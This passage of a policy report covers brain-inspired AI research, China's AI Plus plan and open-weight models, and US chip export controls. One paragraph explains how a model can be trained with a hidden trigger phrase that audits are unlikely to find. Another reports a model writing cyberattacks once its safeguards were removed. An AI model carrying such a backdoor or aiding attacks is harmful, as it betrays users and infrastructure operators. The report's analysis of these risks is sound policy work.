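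China has continued to fund the field. In December 2025 its science ministry invited proposals for brain-inspired chips and the software to run on them, according to a notice from NYU Shanghai (2025). The same month, officials unveiled an industry fund for brain science of 11.6 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion), the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. The fund is more than three times the size of the first phase of the China Brain Project, but it goes to companies and aims to attract private investors. China's planners have also named brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain to a machine, as an industry of the future.

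The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) pursues the cognitive route most directly. It opened in late 2020 with general AI as its sole mission, according to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that the city of Beijing and the science ministry support it. Its director, the computer vision specialist Zhu Songchun, spent decades in the United States before returning to China. He has told state bodies that the institute's work is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

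BIGAI draws on cognitive science and developmental psychology to build agents that learn more like children, a method Zhu calls "small data, big task". A large language model learns from trillions of words, while a small child learns from far fewer examples by handling objects and watching people. BIGAI's agents need an idea of causes and goals to work out what to do in situations they have never seen.

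In March 2025 the institute presented TongTong 2.0. According to the state newspaper Global Times (2025), the system had the cognitive abilities of a 5- to 6-year-old, up from those of a 2- to 3-year-old a year earlier. A child's age is a poor scale for AI, because language models could already pass professional examinations but lacked the lasting memory of a six-year-old. The comparison would mean much more if TongTong could learn a new household task from as few examples as a child.

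CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* finds that the Chinese government supports several routes to general AI, not only Zhu's, and sponsors research on giving AI systems "values" to guide what they learn by themselves. In a January 2025 speech, translated in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu argued for exploring many paths at once.

### How much AI owes to the brain

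*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, argues that AI's major leaps originated in neuroscience. It points out that early neural networks copied a simple model of the nerve cell, and that convolutional networks, which recognise images, follow the layered organisation of the visual cortex.

Their other examples are weaker. Neuroscientists found that dopamine cells signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. AI researchers use the same signal to train programs by trial and error, but Zador and colleagues note that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had worked it out independently. Zador and colleagues also trace the "attention" in transformers, the design behind most language models, to the way the brain selects what matters. The resemblance is loose, and Google researchers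 introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Its origin at Google also counts against the paper's claim that industry scaled the big ideas but did not generate them.

Image recognition needed both a brain-inspired idea and enough data and compute to make it work. Researchers had convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks did not take over the field until 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team won a contest using more than a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," Zhu wrote to a mentor, according to VnExpress' *‘I have to do it’*.

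Since then compute and data have mattered even more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, which is at least a thousandfold every five years. Engineers also found better ways to train models, mostly by trying changes and keeping those that worked. The credit can't be divided exactly, because good ideas and bigger computers multiply each other's effects. But brain research contributed most of its important ideas to AI decades ago, and there is little sign that its recent discoveries drove the progress of the 2020s.

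### Brain-inspired AI in 2025 and 2026

Zador and colleagues expect this to change because AI built on current methods handles the physical world badly, stops learning after release, and needs too much energy and data. The first weakness hardly affects when human-level AI arrives, since most cognitive work happens at a desk. The third raises costs, which the largest companies have so far been willing to pay.

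The learning gap matters more. A doctor keeps learning from patients, while an AI model mostly stays as it was when training ended. Its makers can train it further, but this tends to damage what it learned earlier. The brain appears to avoid this problem with two systems. The hippocampus stores an event after one or a few exposures, then replays it during sleep to the cortex, which slowly combines it with older knowledge. An AI with both a fast and a slow memory might also learn new things without overwriting old ones. Zador and colleagues present this as a direction for research over the coming decade, but they work in the field and want funding for it, which is a reason to discount their confidence somewhat.

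A 2025 model shows how hard it is to tell whether a brain-inspired design caused a good result. The Singapore company Sapient Intelligence built its Hierarchical Reasoning Model with two linked parts, one slow and one fast, to imitate how brain regions work at different speeds. The model had only 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples, but it scored about 40% on a set of visual puzzles that much larger systems had done poorly on. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, replaced the two-part design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score hardly changed. Most of the gain came from having the model revise its answer repeatedly, a method that doesn't depend on any theory of the brain.

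Public funding of NeuroAI is still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* (2026) invited researchers to propose NeuroAI projects, including energy-efficient chips and models that explain biological mechanisms, but set aside no specific sum for them.

### Testing AI as psychologists test people

Cognitive science has a better record in evaluating AI. Psychologists know that a subject can give the right answer for the wrong reason, so they change the details of a problem and see whether the answer changes as it should. In 2023 some researchers reported that language models could pass a standard test of whether a child understands other people's beliefs. In one version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the child must predict what someone who reads the label will think is inside. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone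 could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate. Newer models do far better, and the method is just as useful for testing them.

The tests of human-level AI from Google DeepMind and from Hendrycks and colleagues draw on cognitive science too. But tests for people assume that certain abilities go together. Someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always follow a simple instruction, so an examiner can infer one ability from the other. AI abilities are much more uneven, so examiners have to test each one.

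Brain research has also influenced how researchers study the inside of AI models. They switch off part of a network and see which ability it loses, much as neurologists learned from patients with brain injuries. In an AI model they can record every unit, repeat the experiment exactly and undo the damage. These are better experimental conditions than neuroscientists have, and more brain scans would probably help AI researchers little. A government that wants better tests would do more good by paying cognitive scientists to work with its AI testing office, where they could write new tests within months.

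### Studying the effects on people

The three brain programmes offer little evidence on how AI will affect people, because their budgets went mainly to biology, medicine and computing. The BRAIN Initiative does fund research on the ethics of privacy and the ownership of brain data. According to COSSA, House appropriators want NIH to study whether children's growing use of digital media is linked to suicidal thoughts. Much of the wider research on how people learn, make decisions and judge what to believe would normally depend on the science foundation's threatened directorate.

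The longer governments wait to fund research on whether AI tutors weaken children's memory or reasoning, the harder it becomes to do. Researchers need to compare children who use AI with similar children who don't, and the second group gets smaller every year. Later grants can't recover measurements that nobody took. A government will want the results almost at once if human-level AI comes early, and the same studies will still help schools and employers deal with weaker systems if it comes late.

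### A small bet in case the main route stalls

The usual argument for public money is that companies have concentrated on one method, and a small investment in another protects the country if the first stops improving. Zador and colleagues want alternatives ready whether this happens in three years or fifteen. CSET has also recommended that the US government support other routes to general AI, partly because China does.

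Suppose a programme costs $400 million a year for ten years, or $4 billion in all. If, to use invented probabilities, there is a 30% chance that the main route to human-level AI stalls, and a 5% chance that the programme then supplies the missing idea, the programme has a 1.5% chance of success. It breaks even if success is worth about $267 billion, well under half of what the four largest American spenders plan to invest this year. If the chance of a stall is only 3%, success would have to be worth about $2.7 trillion.

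The bet is even weaker if human-level AI arrives soon, because brain research is slow. The BRAIN Initiative's NeuroAI plan starts with two years of exploratory grants and would scale up successful approaches only in years six to ten, or roughly 2031 to 2035. A plan to map primate brains in two dozen countries, which scientists launched in Shanghai in September 2025, will take 25 years, according to Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025). If human-level AI arrives in 2028, neither will have helped to build it, and brain research will no longer serve as insurance. There would still be good reason to keep collecting brain data for medicine. Supporters could argue that powerful AI would make the data more valuable, and the BRAIN Initiative already holds nearly 12 petabytes.

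The portfolio argument is persuasive for a government concerned mainly with competitiveness, but much less so for one that fears loss of control. A stall would hurt a country's AI companies, but it would give the government more time to prepare tests, laws and agreements. Funding a second route could end that delay, which raises *d*, the extra chance of early arrival in the earlier formula. Both kinds of government can still value the trained researchers that such funding keeps in the field, since Britain found after 1973 that they take a long time to replace.

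### Open results and rival states

Publicly funded brain research is usually open. The BRAIN Initiative requires shared standards and builds common databases, so a discovery made with American money can help a Chinese laboratory as soon as it is published. The movement of scientists raises the same concern about helping Chinese research. According to CSET, about 30 leading scientists at BIGAI studied at American and British universities, and several of them trained under US government programmes.

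The danger would be greatest if someone discovered how to train AI with as little data and energy as the brain uses. Such a method could be described in one paper, and it would let a country with few advanced chips build much stronger AI. Most neuroscience is far from producing such a method. An engineer can learn very little about training a model from a map of a mouse's visual cortex. Keeping this kind of research secret would slow down work on epilepsy and dementia.

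Restrictions might also achieve less than their supporters hope. CSET finds that foreign support is important to China's AI programmes but is not their main driver. Its analysts learned this largely from papers and announcements that Chinese scientists had published openly, and they could lose that source if both countries began to hide their work. A funder could instead keep biological findings open and ask for a security review only when a project produces a training method that sharply reduces the compute or data an AI system needs. Reviewers would have to agree on how large a reduction counts before the first such result, because nobody can withdraw an idea once it is published.

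## China's AI Plus plan

The Chinese government supports several routes to general AI, including brain research, but most of its AI policy aims to get people and companies to use existing AI. Officials call this policy "AI Plus", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus medicine.

### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats AI Plus as a continuation of that plan. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 the government has moved back and forth between promoting growth and tightening control, depending on how advanced its leaders think Chinese technology is and how the economy is doing.

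China's State Council launched AI Plus in August 2025 with *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

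These targets may be easier to meet than they sound. The State Council does not define the penetration rate, and it counts AI phones, connected cars and wearables among smart devices. If nine in ten people carried a phone with an AI assistant, officials could claim success even if few factories had changed how they work. The follow-up plan for manufacturing is easier to check. Ministries want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models by 2027, and they will select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for the rest, according to CSET's translation of *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

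China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026. The government promises "extraordinary measures" to help the country lead in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The government will develop high-performance AI chips and study whether to build very large computing clusters. It also pledges to keep "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

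Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the change is smaller than Trivium suggests, because the 2017 plan had already named general AI as a goal and the new plan, which is very long, gives AGI only a few words. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing's priority is to spread practical uses of AI through the economy.

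The same Chinese term can be translated as either "general AI" or "AGI", which adds to the confusion. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that Chinese officials use it for systems with abilities across many fields, and connect it with goals such as higher factory productivity. The commission's definition of AGI is far more demanding, so a Chinese official who endorses general AI may mean something much more modest than an American reader assumes.

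### Money, chips and censorship

The central government invests through guidance funds, which put state money alongside private money in young companies and absorb part of the risk. The State Council wants more of this "patient capital", along with clearer rules on sharing losses and selling stakes. Provinces and cities add their own subsidies, often for the same industries. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

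Many cities also issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a start-up's bill for renting chips from a data centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers (about $84 million) in July 2025. The vouchers work quickly because the data centres already exist. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* argues that the state can do little more to speed up research, but can get much more out of the country's computers by coordinating them. The five-year plan includes a national system for monitoring computing capacity and matching it with users.

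State buyers also create a market for Chinese chips. The government has promised to buy more "independently innovated" products, and in 2025 it reportedly told data centres built with state money to stop using foreign AI chips. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Buyers accept higher costs and slower work now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers to learn from.

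The government controls AI mainly through registration. Since 2023, companies have had to assess a chatbot's security and file details with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. Under a technical standard from 2024, a company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The model must also answer at least 95% of a second set of harmless questions, many of them about China's politics, history and culture, so that a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

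Regulators designed these rules to control what the public reads. A company doesn't have to register a powerful model that it trains and uses only internally, although a human-level system would probably first be used this way. In the five-year plan, the government promises to manage AI risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. That could close the gap, but the plan includes no details or deadline.

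### Is China racing to human-level AI?

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four interpretations of China's aims and concludes that the truth is a messy, changing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one.

The clearest signs of a race come from companies. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), which draws on interviews with a dozen specialists, cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that shows Liang is devoted to building AGI. Moonshot, another leading developer, names AGI and global expansion as its goals. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that other Chinese laboratories discuss self-improving AI on their earnings calls. Chorzempa admits to being an outlier in taking these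 ambitions so seriously, and adds that the laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security.

Specialists disagree more about the government. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* cites a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi treated breakthroughs in AI as a source of national power, and AGI programmes that Beijing and several provinces have run since 2020. It also argues that AI Plus wrote AGI-linked targets into national policy. This last argument is weak because the numerical targets measure the use of devices and agents, so officials could meet them without any progress towards human-level AI.

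Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee the opposite in April, testifying that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI rather than to reach AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of Thompson's interviewees, agrees that Xi sees AI as a technology that helps many industries. Sheehan says that Americans, unlike China's leaders, interpret each new result as evidence about whether AGI is near.

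Chinese companies' low spending on AI seems to support Chan and Sheehan, but it is poor evidence of low ambition because American export controls keep those companies from buying all the advanced chips they want. Cheung and Wang put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology firms and less than $40 billion for their Chinese rivals combined. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, by comparison, Beijing committed $200 billion to reaching AGI within a year.

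A state trying to reach human-level AI first would probably gather its chips in one or two laboratories. Beijing instead gives computing vouchers to large numbers of small companies, and its five-year plan goes no further than feasibility studies for the largest clusters. Merging laboratories or moving chips from customers to one secret project would be a much better warning sign than another mention of general AI in a plan.

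Some Chinese researchers, however, expect human-level AI to develop gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents state support for this idea. If these researchers are right, filling factories with robots is also a way to pursue human-level AI. But if AI reaches human level by automating software research, as Kokotajlo expects, factory data will have contributed little.

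On balance, several Chinese companies are racing to build human-level AI and the government is helping them, but it has not organised its policy around winning that race. Nobody has yet shown that China has a crash programme, so American officials who cite one to justify their own would be relying on an unproven claim.

### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Many Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone can download a model, change it and run it. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat every rival in blind tests of one kind of programming, and published its full weights later that month.

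Cheung and Wang trace this strategy partly to China's shortage of compute. Liang told investors that the country has only 5% as much as the United States, which puts it about two years behind. When a company publishes a model, developers around the world improve it at their own expense. Foreign users also run it on their own chips, so the company needs fewer data centres. Chinese chipmakers can study the weights and adjust their hardware and software to suit the model.

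Openness also helps companies overcome distrust. Li Zixuan, a director at the Chinese developer Zhipu, said that Americans won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers, so Zhipu has to publish its models to enter that market. It then earns money from hosting and other services. This works only if enough users become customers, and some companies have chosen not to publish some models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but not Qwen 3 Max.

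The government rewards open release because open models increase China's influence. Under AI Plus, it encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work and to count such work when evaluating academics. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which offers developing countries access to models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that accept the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have made more than 100,000 versions of Qwen, one of the Chinese models.

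China's government is very concerned with control, yet it lets companies publish model files that nobody can recall. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough compute to threaten China with such a model, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better ones. This argument is reasonable for states but much weaker for criminals, who need only enough compute for one successful attack.

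Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules for more capable models. Under a scheme from Chen Bing of Nankai University, companies would register ordinary open models, submit frontier models to security assessments and export controls, and generally not publish the most sensitive ones. These tiers are not yet law, but the Ministry of Commerce has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Officials at those meetings suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

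### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. They found that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Much of this use is hard to trace because a company can rename a model and build it into another product.

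The chairmen's three examples were Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs modified Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi, Slashdot reports. Airbnb's chief executive had said a year earlier that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025)).

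Garbarino and Moolenaar fear that Beijing is buying market share. They point to state investors and subsidised compute that keep Chinese developers going through heavy losses, and to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate terms. They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect answers from American models and training their own models on those answers, a method called distillation. Distillation can save a developer a great deal of research, but it doesn't easily explain how Kimi K3 came first in a blind test, since a model that only imitates others would probably not beat them all.

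The cyber risks are more immediate. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could write complete cyberattacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of compute can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. The chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions that autumn.

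Their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Companies would also keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Senator Tom Cotton has separately called for a ban on Chinese models in federal agencies and their contractors, arguing that the models may contain backdoors and that audits offer limited assurance (Semafor, *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*).

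Cotton is right about audits. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a secret phrase. If the phrase is five words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and testers will almost certainly never try the right one. This is a good reason to keep such models away from power stations, but a much weaker reason to keep them from low-stakes work such as summarising complaints about holiday rentals.

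A wider ban would be hard to enforce. According to Slashdot, Chan considers it impossible to ban open models outright, though the government can control what it buys. Banning American companies from using them also wouldn't stop hackers from downloading the same files. The chairmen's comparison with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, isn't entirely convincing either. Congress had to create a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, from American networks, whereas the chairmen themselves estimate that replacing a model can take months. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it if relations with China break down, although it may not get the next version.

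American companies would have less reason to use Chinese models if they had a good alternative at a similar price, which the chairmen admit they lack. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). This would help reduce dependence on Chinese models and the risk of backdoors. But Chinese laboratories and criminals could download American weights too, so officials would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to release in open models, as Chen proposes for China.

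### The bet on diffusion

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American strategy as a theory that countries win by building the best models, and the Chinese strategy as a theory that they win by using AI most widely. If human-level AI comes late, wide use has a large advantage. As an invented example, suppose American models have a quality of 100 and people use them in 40% of the work where they would help, while Chinese models have a quality of 80 and people use them in 70%. Multiplying quality by use gives a benefit of 40 for the United States and 56 for China. A country with worse models could therefore gain more from AI every year for decades.

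China might not gain as much as this suggests. Managers may install AI to please officials and then hardly use it. In the five-year plan, the government also admits that the economy suffers from strong supply, weak demand and pressure on jobs. Factories that produce more with fewer workers could make all three problems worse. Under AI Plus, the government plans to assess risks to employment and steer investment towards work that creates jobs, but it has set no target for either.

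If human-level AI comes early, how much China loses by its bet depends on whether the first country to reach it gains a lasting lead. Sheehan doubts that it would and says specialists in nuclear security do too. CNAS argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, which might prove too costly or unworkable. China's wide use of AI could help it do this, since its companies would already have the data, equipment and habits needed to use a better model.

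Suppose there is a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early and, if it does, a 20% chance that the winner's lead lasts. Coming second would then be disastrous with a probability of 6%. China has so little compute that switching all its efforts from spreading AI to frontier development might raise its chance of being first by only five percentage points, which would cut the probability of disaster by 0.3 percentage points. If spreading AI brings benefits worth 10, the switch makes sense only if the harm from the disaster would exceed about 3,300. With as many chips as the United States, China might raise its chance of being first by 40 percentage points, and the threshold would fall to about 420. Beijing's restraint may therefore be due as much to its shortage of chips as to its beliefs about AI, and could end if the shortage did.

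China's fallback is to catch up quickly after someone else succeeds. Zhipu was five months behind Mythos Preview in hacking, which suggests that this can work, at least in that area. Five months could still be too long if the leader's systems were improving themselves, and catching up would become harder if American laboratories stopped selling access to their best models.

The early arrival of human-level AI would also expose gaps in security. Beijing wants AI agents throughout business and government by 2027, where a hacked or uncontrollable system could do the most damage. A Chinese laboratory might publish a human-level model before the government had agreed on its tiers. The Ministry of Commerce could probably order companies within days to stop releasing new models, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

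## American controls on chip exports to China

China is short of AI chips partly because of American policy. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to try to keep the most powerful chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Presidents Biden and Trump have both used these controls, but they disagreed about how strict to be, and Trump has changed his policy more than once.

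### Why chips

Building a frontier model takes skilled people, good methods, data, electricity and chips. People, methods and stolen weights cross borders easily, but chips are physical goods that officials can count. One of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, a cabinet of 72 chips, weighs nearly two tonnes. The US government has also applied export orders to an American company's models.

Few companies can make AI chips. An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data, as Epoch AI explains in a study of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures their logic dies. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the advanced HBM. TSMC needs machines that print extremely fine circuits with ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands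 sells them. All these companies depend on American technology, so the US government claims the right to decide where their products go.

A country that loses access can't replace these suppliers quickly. CNAS (2026) finds that the supply of AI chips now limits how fast anyone can build data centres, and that new factories take years to build. The number of chips each model needs is also growing. OpenAI used about 25,000 to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and a single frontier model may need millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

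### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set two limits for chips sold to China, one on computing power and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip that exceeded both needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Nvidia therefore made versions of its chips for China with slower connections but almost the same computing power. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these chips to train the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough.

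In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on connections and tightened the limit on computing power. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the computing power of the H100, its leading chip at the time, but faster memory. Fast memory matters a great deal when a model is answering users, so the H20 was more useful than its computing power suggested. Any numerical limit gives a chipmaker a reason to design the best chip it can just below that limit.

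In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI considers this enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. The rule took effect within weeks, but on that estimate it would take closer to two years to limit chip production.

The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the caps might drive countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia towards Chinese technology, the outcome the rule was meant to prevent. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May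 2025, days before companies had to comply.

Trump had tightened the rules for China a month earlier by requiring licences for the H20. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the following quarter, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The administration allowed the sales again three months after halting them, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later asked for 15% of the revenue.

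In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than those previously allowed, in return for 25% of sales. The H200 was then one generation old, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI computing clusters mainly used chips from that generation. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. But sales were not guaranteed, because Beijing was discouraging companies from buying American chips.

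### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, the controls allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries that they couldn't import, and use them over the internet. Epoch AI's list of large data centres includes one at Nusajaya in Malaysia with the computing power of about 490,000 H100 chips. Renting a sixth of a site that size would give a company as much computing power as one of China's largest AI data centres.

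BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November, which took effect four days later. It restored part of the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had withdrawn eighteen months earlier. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use restricted chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

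The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. BIS must therefore enforce a rule whose content others decided, and much will depend on how it interprets the word "significant".

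Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home and run them for customers overseas.

### Megaspeed and Congress

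Southeast Asia also matters for smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and Congress is investigating whether some went on to China. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees in private for 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. But Huang's written statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips there, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026). On 3 December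 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

After the House interview, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang's testimony had shown "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know, so a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company (Gioino, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026). Nvidia will find that defence hard to sustain if the letters contain clear warnings about Megaspeed, and Commerce will have to explain why it sent none if they don't.

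Public evidence about Megaspeed remains incomplete. At the start of December, public records did not establish that anyone had illegally diverted chips to China (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe*). A week later, the Justice Department charged an executive who had worked with Megaspeed over an alleged scheme to redirect Nvidia chips there, but no court has yet tested the charge (Holt, 2026, *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*).

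Nvidia now promises to make cloud companies verify who is using its chips and where, and says it will support limits set by Congress, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Bills in the current Congress would reduce reliance on such promises. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to be able to verify their location. One method is to send a chip a signal and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

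Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block sales of powerful chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. That would make it harder for a president to reverse export policy suddenly. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### How far behind China is in compute

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve an American lead and so buy time. The evidence for a lead is strong. Huawei will produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. The full study measures this in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one H100:

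| Estimated output in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Even Huawei's output depends partly on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM, while 750,000 will use slower memory that China can make itself and 510,000 will rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, citing IFP, puts Huawei's share even lower, at 1 to 2% of American output.

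SemiAnalysis has been more optimistic about Chinese production, calculating that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend logic dies a year if they gave all their advanced capacity to them. The two estimates are compatible because a logic die is of little use without memory, and Epoch AI finds that China's worst shortage is of memory. Epoch AI's forecast would be too low if China's memory makers expanded much faster than expected.

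Smuggling narrows the gap. SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100-equivalent needs roughly 1 to 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Huawei will produce in all of 2026, although the smuggling probably took several years. If the estimate is right, enforcing the existing rules would matter about as much as holding back Chinese chipmaking.

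China has more compute than its current chip production suggests, because Chinese companies have also bought or smuggled Nvidia chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution says the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one.

### Turning the gap into time

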